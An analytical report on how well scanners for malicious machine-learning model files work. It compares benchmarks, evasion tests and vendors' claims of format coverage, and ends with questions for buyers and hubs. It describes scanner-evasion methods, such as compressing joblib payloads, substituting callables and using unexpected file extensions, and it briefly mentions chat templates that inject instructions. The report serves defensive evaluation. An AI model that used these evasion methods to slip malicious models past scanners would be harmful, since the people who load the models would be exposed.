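ModelAudit flagged 92% of the harmless families in this benchmark, far more than in tests on other collections. eBay's harmless files are much harder to tell apart from malicious ones because many contain custom serialization, which rebuilds objects through the same mechanism an attack would use.

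Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a warning about such a file can be useful. They label files by what each one does, whereas ModelAudit and Fickling also warn about what a file could do. If the labels recorded dangerous capabilities instead, ModelAudit's 60 false alarms would be correct. ModelScan would have missed 40 of the 62 dangerous families it gave a verdict on, and its recall would fall from 100% to 35%. Its perfect score depends on the choice of labels as well as on excluding unfinished scans.

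The researchers generated the whole corpus themselves, so many of the files probably have a similar structure. A single feature that ModelScan cannot handle could cause dozens of incomplete scans, and the 78 it left unfinished (including all 10 damaged pickles) may have only a few causes. So the 49.6% decision rate is a poor guide to how often ModelScan would fail on models from a hub.

The corpus also contains only pickles, PyTorch files and containers with pickles inside, and all three scanners are meant to handle pickle. It has no files in formats such as GGUF or ONNX, where gaps in support are more likely.

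Leaving the damaged pickles unlabelled is cautious, but it excludes a method that attackers have used. The broken pickles that ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face ran their payload before the loader reached the fault. ModelAudit and Fickling reported non-security findings for all 10 damaged families, and ModelScan's scans were incomplete. A report that a pickle is damaged is a good reason not to load it, even if the study does not count it as a detection.

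Lan and colleagues also tested whether a misleading or missing file extension would change the scanners' results. They gave files from five malicious families extensions such as `.txt` or `.py`, or removed the extension. The results stayed the same in all 15 comparisons, five for each scanner.

### The same payload in different containers

eBay's benchmark does not separate the content of an attack from its packaging. Ali and Case did so when they tested ModelShield and four static scanners on 29 evasion variants that other researchers had published. In 25 of them, the payload tried to read the user's private key for SSH, a system for logging in to other computers. The remaining four abused TensorFlow operations.

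| Group | Variants | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling | ModelAudit | ModelShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted callables | 15 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Containers and loading paths | 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| TensorFlow operations | 4 | 0 (flagged 2) | Not supported | Not supported | 0 (flagged 4) | 4 |

Ali and Case took the callables for the first group from a study by Liu and colleagues. Most are less familiar functions from Python or machine learning libraries that can do the same things as the functions scanners usually forbid. The group also includes several of the usually forbidden functions, so not all of ModelScan's seven detections are of disguised attacks.

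ModelScan and PickleScan missed variants because their denylists did not include the callable used. ModelAudit missed only one, because it hung and never finished, which would be an incomplete scan in eBay's scheme. Fickling caught all 15, but the test contained no harmless files, so it does not show whether Fickling would have flagged those too.

In the second group, the payload was in different containers or reached the loader in an unusual way. Fickling's detections fell from 15 of 15 to 3 of 10, and ModelAudit's from 14 of 15 to 5 of 10.

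The clearest evidence comes from the joblib format. Ali and Case found that all four static scanners caught the payload in an uncompressed joblib file but missed it in each of the five compressed versions they tested.

Compression changes the file's bytes, so the name of the dangerous callable normally no longer appears in them. The joblib library decompresses the file while loading it, and the payload still runs. A scanner that does not decompress the file cannot find the name even if it is on the scanner's denylist, so adding more callables to the list would not help.

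ModelAudit's five misses are surprising because, according to Promptfoo, its joblib checks decompress a file and examine the pickle inside. Promptfoo's documentation may describe a newer version than the one Ali and Case used. ModelAudit also flagged all seven joblib models from their spring scan of Hugging Face, including one from a repository whose name describes the file as compressed. It may have flagged that model for another reason, or something other than compression in the five test files may have caused the misses. Ali and Case record only whether each scanner caught the payload, not whether ModelAudit warned that its analysis was incomplete, which it does when it recognises such a gap, according to PyPI.

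The scanners differed more on the other containers. PickleScan and ModelAudit caught the payload in PyTorch's usual ZIP archive, but only ModelAudit caught it in the older TAR archive. ModelScan missed both. Each variant had only one file, so this does not prove that ModelScan cannot open PyTorch archives, and it had caught most of the malicious files in the PickleBall dataset. ModelScan was also the only scanner to miss a pickle in this group that was designed to make a scanner's parser fail while Python could still load it.

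ModelShield caught all 10 because it opens each file with the library that a victim would use. If joblib unpacks a compressed model, for example, ModelShield does not need its own code for the compression method. But its developers chose a payload that reads a private key, which ModelShield can observe and which matches one of its patterns. If the payload had only printed text, ModelShield would probably have let all 25 variants through. The test is good evidence that packaging does not hide a known behaviour from ModelShield, but it does not measure detection of behaviours outside its patterns.

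### TensorFlow operations and uncounted alarms

The last four variants came from Zhu and colleagues' research on abusing TensorFlow. One reveals the victim's network address, one leaks a file, one runs code and one gives the attacker shell access. All four are SavedModel graphs made from legitimate operations, so they contain no forbidden Python function for a scanner to find.

ModelScan flagged the file leak and the shell access, and ModelAudit flagged all four. Ali and Case counted none of these as detections, because both scanners flagged harmless models in the same way. ModelAudit's warnings were about operations that save and restore a model's weights, which ordinary models also use.

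This reasonably tests whether a scanner can distinguish an attack from normal use, but it is stricter than the rule for the other 25 variants, where a scanner got credit for any alarm. Ali and Case did not check whether scanners would also flag harmless pickles with contents similar to those variants. Under the more lenient rule, ModelScan would get credit for two of the four TensorFlow attacks and ModelAudit for all four. A total out of 29 would mix the two standards, so the groups are best read separately.

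ModelShield detected all four attacks while the loaded model was running, but its descriptions of the attacks may be less accurate than its verdicts. For the variant that only reveals a network address, it also reported theft of hardware information, because the program had read processor details before connecting to a server. Machine learning software often reads those details for ordinary reasons, so ModelShield may have counted TensorFlow's normal activity as part of the attack.

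### Malicious Skops files labelled "Safe"

A scanner's failure to read a file does little harm if the user finds out. Digregorio and colleagues tested whether Hugging Face users would find out. They chose Hugging Face because it was the only one of the five hubs they studied that documented any model scanning.

With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded working exploits for the six flaws they had found in Keras and Skops. Each exploit opened a shell, and they did not disguise it. They uploaded the exploits several weeks after the flaws became public, so the scanners' developers had some time to respond. One of the Skops flaws became public on 26 July 2025, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-54413* (2025).

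For comparison, the researchers uploaded five more Keras models. Two had a harmless Lambda layer, one had a malicious one, and two had no Lambda layer. PickleScan returned "not a pickle" for all 11 files, and ClamAV returned "No issue" for all of them. The other results varied.

| File | Protect AI | JFrog | Hugging Face's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, first flaw | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
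| Keras, second flaw | Suspicious | Queued | None |
| Keras, third flaw (HDF5, malicious Lambda layer) | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops, first flaw | No issue | Not a model | **Safe** |
| Skops, second flaw | No issue | Not a model | **Safe** |
| Skops, third flaw (a pickle) | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, harmless Lambda layer, HDF5 | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, harmless Lambda layer, `.keras` | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
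| Keras, malicious Lambda layer, `.keras` | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, no Lambda layer, HDF5 | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| Keras, no Lambda layer, `.keras` | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Hugging Face labelled two malicious Skops files "Safe", although none of its scanners supported the format. In eBay's scheme, "not a pickle" and "not a model" both mean "not applicable". Protect AI's "No issue" is more misleading because it looks the same as the result of a real check, although Protect AI's threat catalogue had no entry for Skops. ClamAV searched the files for known malware but was not designed to find flaws of this kind.

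According to Digregorio and colleagues, Hugging Face labels a file with the most severe result from any scanner. This works well when at least one scanner can analyse the file. For example, only Protect AI detected the exploit for the first Keras flaw, and the file was still marked "Unsafe". But "not applicable" has no severity, so a file that no scanner can analyse gets the same label as one that several scanners have examined and cleared.

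A scanner that selects files by extension can miss a payload it would otherwise recognise. The third Skops exploit is an ordinary malicious pickle with the extension `.skops`. To find out why PickleScan had not recognised it, the researchers uploaded the same file under other names. PickleScan flagged it as malicious when the name ended in `.pkl`, `.pt`, `.h5` or `.onnx`, but not when it ended in `.skops`, `.json` or `.keras`. eBay's renaming test had found no such problem, but it did not include PickleScan or any of those three extensions.

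The Keras results show that a scanner that supports a format may still not give a useful verdict. Protect AI rated both harmless Lambda layers "Suspicious" but found no issue with the malicious one in a `.keras` file. JFrog rated all four plain Lambda models "Unsafe", including the harmless ones, which it described as containing malicious code. The exploit for the second Keras flaw stayed in JFrog's queue even after the researchers uploaded it again, so Hugging Face never gave it a label.

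In a survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of the 53 experienced respondents (74%) said they would be more comfortable loading a model if it came from a hub with integrated scanners, such as Hugging Face. If many users feel this way, a "Safe" label on an unexamined file could make an attack more likely to succeed.

### Whether the label has changed

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment, so it is uncertain how Hugging Face would label the two Skops files today. The available documentation does not indicate a change. JFrog's list of the model types it scans still did not include Skops in October 2026, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits `.keras` files, which JFrog's scanner flagged in the experiment. Palo Alto Networks' *Supported Model Formats*, last updated in October 2025, includes scikit-learn models among the formats that the company's own product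 checks, but does not mention Skops. The scikit-learn entry may refer only to pickle and joblib files, which are also used to save scikit-learn models.

Hugging Face's explanation of its scan badges doesn't mention a badge for unsupported formats. ClamAV checks every file on the hub, so a Skops file should usually have at least one real scan result, even if no scanner has checked how the model will load.

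A later case suggests the wider problem has continued. Chhabria describes a demonstration file in TFLite, TensorFlow's format for small devices, with four malicious operators. VirusTotal, JFrog and ClamAV all reported "No issue", although TFLite is not on JFrog's list either. VirusTotal's results have appeared on Hugging Face only since October 2025, so this comparison is probably more recent than the Skops experiment. Chhabria works on ModelAudit, a competing scanner, and does not give the overall label.

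ModelAudit now has a set of checks for Skops, but it is not one of Hugging Face's scanners. Promptfoo's documentation lists all three Skops flaws by their CVE numbers, but its descriptions do not match what Digregorio and colleagues found. For example, one flaw is that Skops's documentation function silently switches to joblib, but Promptfoo's documentation attributes this flaw to functions passed as arguments to a model. It also treats only versions before 0.12.0 as vulnerable, although that flaw was fixed in 0.13.0. It lists pipelines as dangerous components, which could cause many false alarms because pipelines are common in scikit-learn models. Digregorio and colleagues have published their exploits or the scripts that generate them, so anyone could test whether ModelAudit detects them.

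## Judging a claim that a scanner covers many formats

Anyone choosing a scanner needs to know which files it can assess, and makers usually state how many formats their scanner covers. The current figures are more than 35 for Guardian, more than 42 for ModelAudit and 36 for ModelShield. These figures aren't directly comparable because each maker counts something different.

### What the makers count

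Chhabria credits Guardian with "35+" formats. Palo Alto Networks, which bought Guardian's maker, Protect AI, now sells model scanning as Prisma AIRS and words the claim in several ways. Its *AI Supply Chain Security* advertises 35+ "model formats", and its *AI Model Security* advertises 35+ "model file types". Its November 2025 datasheet, *Prisma AIRS AI Model Security*, gives Hugging Face Transformers and scikit-learn as examples of formats, but both are software libraries. People save scikit-learn models as pickle, joblib, Skops or ONNX files, so a buyer can't tell from "supports scikit-learn" which of these the scanner can read.

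The company's documentation includes a list of formats, last updated on 28 October 2025. It has 20 main headings, or 37 entries if every variant is counted, so "35+" probably counts variants. Keras alone accounts for eight entries. The list also includes ordinary JSON files, index files for safetensors, and TensorFlow Hub, a place to download models. It omits joblib, NeMo and llamafile, although the company's threat catalogue has entries that apply to all three.

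Swanson put the number of formats at over 20 when announcing Prisma AIRS 2.0 in October 2025, and the figure in the datasheet a month later was over 35. The two ways of counting may explain the increase. The list from between those dates supports roughly either figure, depending on which method is used, so the scanner may not have gained any formats.

Protect AI's *Stay Secure Without Disrupting AI Innovation*, an older, undated page, claims that Guardian detects serialization attacks in 17 formats, compared with 9 for the company's open-source tool. This is more useful to a buyer than "35+" because it at least specifies the threat.

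ModelAudit's format count also varies by source. Its PyPI page gives a count of 44 "registered scanners" (sets of checks) and has a 30-row table of supported formats. Chhabria claims "42+ formats", but the accompanying comparison table has 40 rows, of which 32 are model formats. The rest are archives, compressed files, container image layers, configuration files, templates and a statistical analysis of weights, which is a check rather than a format.

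ModelShield's 36 formats are file extensions and names. Ali and Case list `.engine`, `.plan` and `.trt` separately, though all three hold models for Nvidia's TensorRT. Their 17 "frameworks" include pickle and PMML, which are file formats.

| Tool | Advertised | What the figure seems to count | Other ways to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian, now Prisma AIRS | 35+ | Variants in the documentation | 20 main headings |
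| ModelAudit | 42+ | Model formats, containers, configuration files and one analysis | 32 model formats, or over 60 extensions and file names |
| ModelShield | 36 | File extensions and names | 17 frameworks |

ModelAudit would have over 60 formats if they were counted in ModelShield's way. Counting extensions can also undercount formats, because a `.bin` file might contain a pickle, a ZIP archive, safetensors data or an ONNX model. A buyer who ranks the tools by these counts is comparing different units, even though none of the counts is dishonest.

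### Six levels of support

Even when everyone counts formats the same way, saying that a scanner "supports" a format can mean anything from recognizing the file's name to detecting real attacks in the file. Each level below builds on the one before it.

1. **Recognising the file.** The scanner works out which format it has been given. ModelAudit reads the first bytes of ambiguous files, according to Promptfoo. PickleScan failed at this level when it ignored a malicious pickle with the extension `.skops`.
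2. **Parsing it.** The scanner reads the file's internal structure. This can depend on the installation: ModelAudit runs on Python 3.10 to 3.13, but its optional ONNX package is only available up to 3.12. PyPI recommends a command, `modelaudit doctor`, that lists the checks a particular installation cannot run.
3. **Opening containers.** Keras and NeMo files can have other model files inside them, and joblib loads compressed payloads directly, as Protect AI points out. ModelAudit's users can choose which checks to run, and anyone who wants to examine pickles in a ZIP archive has to select both `zip` and `pickle`.
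4. **Having a rule for each threat.** Guardian looked for architectural backdoors in ONNX models before it did so in TensorFlow's. Protect AI added the TensorFlow check between October 2024 and April 2025. A format can be on the supported list for years before the scanner has a rule for a particular attack.
5. **Passing tests on malicious and harmless files.** A rule may miss the attack it was written for, or flag half the harmless files in that format.
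6. **Reporting where support ends.** When the scanner cannot finish, its output should look different from a clean result.

A format count usually refers to one of the first two levels. There is much less evidence for the fifth. Chhabria reports that the ModelAudit team scanned over 1,000 models in 14 formats and had no false positives in a final run of 100. The team had already fixed the false alarms from earlier rounds, so the final run mainly shows that the fixes worked.

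When ModelAudit expanded to 42+ formats, its developers tested it on "an additional 200+ models", again with no false alarms. If they spread those models evenly over the 28 or so new formats, each format got about seven. A check that wrongly flags one harmless file in three would still pass a test of seven harmless files about one time in seventeen. ModelAudit later flagged 91 of the 252 harmless files in the PickleBall dataset, even though these were pickle-based models, the kind its developers had worked on longest.

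Chhabria also reports that ModelAudit found 16 issues in 11 test files and ModelScan only 3. Webster writes in *ModelAudit vs ModelScan* that the files included five pickles, one of them harmless, and three configuration files. Chhabria's comparison table shows that ModelScan does not cover configuration files, so the difference in counts partly reflects which formats each tool covers. The counts also don't give a detection rate for either tool, because one file can have several issues.

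#### When a tool admits that it cannot scan

The sixth level is easy to misinterpret. If coverage in eBay's benchmark were measured by how rarely a tool declined a file, ModelScan would score 100%, despite its many unfinished scans, and Fickling would score 83%, because it explicitly declined 25 of the 145 families. Lan and colleagues report this measure but warn that it does not demonstrate format support.

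Palo Alto Networks provides more detail than most scanner makers. Its integration with Cortex XSOAR, the company's software for automating security work, returns the numbers of files scanned and skipped, the scanner's version, the formats it detected and any error code. A separate field gives the overall outcome for the model, "allowed" or "blocked". It is unclear from the field descriptions whether a model with skipped files can still be "allowed", so a customer who reads only that field should find out.

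Size limits also affect coverage. Microsoft lists GGUF and safetensors among the formats that its cloud security service can scan, but the service cannot scan files over 10 GB. A language model with nine billion weights, stored at two bytes per weight, takes up 18 GB, so the service cannot scan it as a single file, even in a listed format.

### A matrix of formats and threats

Unlike a single number, a table can show which threats a scanner looks for in which formats. The table below uses the PAIT catalogue, whose identifiers combine a format with a class of threat, and the descriptions of Palo Alto Networks' security rules. "Documented" means the company has published an entry or rule for the combination. "Tested" means outsiders have also published results for the company's scanner on such files, whether or not it did well. "Unknown" means neither has been published.

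| Format | Code that runs on loading | Code or unsafe operations during use | Backdoor in the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Tested | Unknown | Unknown |
| PyTorch | Documented | Documented (TorchScript) | Unknown |
| joblib | Documented | Unknown | Unknown |
| Keras | Tested | Documented | Unknown |
| SavedModel | Unknown | Documented | Documented |
| ONNX | Unknown | Unknown | Documented |
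| GGUF | Documented (chat template) | Unknown | Unknown |
| safetensors | Documented (configuration files) | Unknown | Unknown |
| llamafile | Unknown | Documented | Unknown |
| Skops | Tested, without an entry | Unknown | Unknown |

Only 3 of the 30 cells have outside test results, and all three come from the files that Digregorio and colleagues uploaded to Hugging Face. Protect AI's scanner caught the pickle file, had mixed results on Keras files and missed both exploits in genuine Skops files. "Tested" therefore doesn't mean that the scanner passed, and for Skops the test results are the reason to believe that coverage was missing.

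Seventeen cells are unknown, for different reasons.

A scanner does not need a rule for every threat in every format, because some formats cannot carry some threats. A safetensors file, for example, does not store the model's architecture, so nobody can hide an architectural backdoor in it and a scanner does not need to check for one.

Others may be empty because few people have looked. Ali and Case left several frameworks out of their hub scan partly because of "minimal documented attack activity". That is a sensible use of limited time, but if every team reasons this way, nobody will document an attack on those frameworks, and later teams will skip them for the same reason.

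The remaining possibility is that a threat is known but has no published rule. For example, attackers have used GGUF chat templates that add instructions to the conversation, but the catalogue's GGUF entry does not cover them. It is harder to tell whether Keras backdoors are another example. A Keras file stores the architecture, so it could in principle contain a hidden path, but the published entries for such backdoors concern ONNX and SavedModel.

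A company may also have unpublished rules, so an empty cell does not prove that the scanner would miss the threat. A buyer can ask the company about that specific threat.

Some entries do not fit into any row of a matrix of file formats, and such a matrix will always leave out threats that arise from relationships between files. Protect AI's archive-slip entry applies to any model stored as an archive, and its entry on model dependencies concerns a second model.

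### Auditing ModelShield's 36 formats

ModelShield is a good subject for an audit because Ali and Case publish enough detail to check its claimed format coverage. Their table of supported formats lists the loading function that ModelShield monitors for each of the 17 frameworks, which is direct evidence that someone wrote code for all of them.

However, ModelShield can run a model only if the model's framework is also installed. For the hub scan, Ali and Case built five software environments: two for PyTorch, one for TensorFlow and Keras, one for ONNX, and one for classical machine learning. None had the packages for JAX/Flax, CoreML, PaddlePaddle, MXNet or TensorRT, and the researchers excluded models for these frameworks. The scan therefore left out 5 of the 17 frameworks and 10 of the 36 extensions and names.

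The remaining frameworks differ in how much evidence there is for them.

| Frameworks | Extensions and names | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, Transformers, TensorFlow, scikit-learn, NumPy, pickle, Dill | 18 | ModelShield caught at least one malicious model |
| ONNX Runtime, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, PMML | 8 | Eligible for the hub scan, but no malicious example |
| JAX/Flax, CoreML, PaddlePaddle, MXNet, TensorRT | 10 | Left out of the hub scan |

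The first row still overstates coverage. The 41 malicious models from the spring scan fell into six format groups, all of which use pickle, and the PickleBall dataset is also entirely pickle-based. TensorFlow is in the row only because of four SavedModel attacks from other researchers. Ali and Case report no test on a malicious Keras or TensorFlow Lite file. The missing Keras test matters more than the missing TensorFlow Lite test, because 15 of the 91 malicious models that MalHug found in 2024 used Keras Lambda layers.

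ModelShield has an advantage over a static scanner in untested formats because its patterns describe system calls. A program that steals a private key makes much the same calls whether it comes in a pickle or a PaddlePaddle file, so ModelShield needs only a way to load the model and a suitable input, not a new rule for every format. But missing packages caused five of its misses on the PickleBall dataset, and a missing framework could make it miss malicious models across a whole format.

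Installing the package would not be enough for two of the excluded frameworks, CoreML and TensorRT. CoreML makes predictions only on Apple's operating systems, and ModelShield runs on Linux. ModelShield by default loads a TensorRT model without running it, so it would miss a runtime threat.

#### The share of models left out

Ali and Case defend the exclusions because they affected only 0.2% of models. The PyTorch group made up 93.0% of all models, ONNX 3.1%, classical machine learning 2.9%, and TensorFlow and Keras 0.8%. In a scan of 145,000 models, about 135,000 were therefore in the PyTorch group, 1,200 were in TensorFlow and Keras, and 290 were excluded. The scan is strong evidence that ModelShield can process PyTorch models in bulk, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for the other formats.

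GGUF appears neither in this breakdown nor among the 36 formats, although 7% of Hugging Face repositories contained GGUF files in November 2026. The percentages in the breakdown add up to too much for a group of that size to be missing. The researchers may have filtered such models out before counting the 145,000, or placed their repositories in another group because of other files. Either way, 0.2% is the share left out of a collection that was already limited in some way, so it does not measure the share of the whole hub that ModelShield cannot handle.

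These points don't make the claim of "36 formats" false, but a buyer would learn more from being told that ModelShield has loading code for 17 frameworks, that 12 were eligible for its hub scan, and that it has caught malicious models in 7, mostly through pickle. That is a respectable record for a research tool.

### Broad coverage or deep coverage

There are good reasons to support many formats. Attackers move to whatever scanners overlook, as they did with the TAR archive in March 2026 and the GGUF files in November. A format that is rare on a hub may also be the only one a company uses. Palo Alto Networks' list includes RKNN, for Rockchip's processors, and OM, for Huawei's Ascend chips. A scanner that is excellent with pickles but doesn't cover these formats is of little use to a company that builds products on those chips. Rare formats also add up, since 0.2% of Hugging Face's 3.27 million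 repositories would be about 6,500.

Attackers need a format that the victim's software can open, and someone who works only in PyTorch will not load an MXNet model. Attackers therefore have good reason to prefer common formats, and nearly all the malicious model files that researchers have confirmed used pickle, Keras or GGUF. Where researchers look explains some of this pattern, but probably not all of it.

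Supporting more formats also takes effort that could go into checking each one more thoroughly. Chhabria writes that every new format brought its own false alarms. For example, legitimate references to outside data in ONNX models set off the check for suspicious paths, and ordinary GGUF metadata resembled suspicious text. ModelAudit listed the most formats of the static scanners that Ali and Case tested, including joblib, but it missed the payload in all five compressed joblib files. Compressed joblib files are not unusual, so fixing this would help most users more than adding several rare formats.

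An organisation that controls which model files it loads can get most of the benefit of a broad scanner without using one. It can pick the few formats it needs, scan those thoroughly and reject everything else. Palo Alto Networks' rule on approved formats can block an RKNN file, for example, without having to parse it.

A public hub can't do this, because its users upload every kind of file. It needs broader coverage than a company does, and it also has to label the files that its scanners can't check. Otherwise it will repeat Hugging Face's mistake of labelling malicious Skops files "Safe". If a hub has to choose what to fix first, a clear "not scanned" label would probably help more than support for another ten formats, because it protects users of every unsupported format at once.

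### Questions for a buyer or a hub

- **What does the number count?** Ask for the full list, and cross out containers, configuration files and duplicate extensions before comparing it with another tool's.
- **Which version does the claim describe, and from what date?** Lan and colleagues tested ModelAudit 0.2.52, while Ali and Case tested 0.2.45. Results for one version may not hold for the other, or for an installation without the optional packages.
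- **Which threats does the scanner check for in each format we use?** An answer in the form of a matrix is best. "We support GGUF" should lead to further questions about templates that run code, templates that add instructions, and data after the last tensor.
- **How far does it unpack a file, and how large a file can it read?** A buyer can test this by putting a harmless pickle that calls `print` into each container and compression method the company uses. A scanner with an allowlist should flag it every time. For a denylist, the test file needs a harmless call to a function on the list.
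- **Who chose the test files, and how many were there in each format?** A total of 1,000 models means little for ONNX if three of them were ONNX models. The test should include both malicious and harmless files.
- **What is the denominator?** Ask for the detection rate over all the test files as well as over those with a verdict, and for the number of files that the testers removed beforehand.
- **What happens when a scan fails?** Crashes, timeouts, skipped files and unsupported formats should each produce a result that the company's own software can distinguish from "clean". Submit a damaged file and one in an invented format, and see whether the model gets through.
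- **Does the scanner check the files beside the model?** These include Python scripts, configuration files and separate chat templates. Protect AI gives the example of PEFT, a library for small add-ons to models, whose `adapter_config.json` file can name another Hugging Face model to load automatically. The scanner should follow that reference and scan the second model too.
- **When does it scan again?** Microsoft's service scans once a week. A weekly scan could have cleared the Mir2k models before their chat templates changed and not looked at them again for days. A hub should rescan whenever a file changes, and a company should load exactly the version that it scanned.
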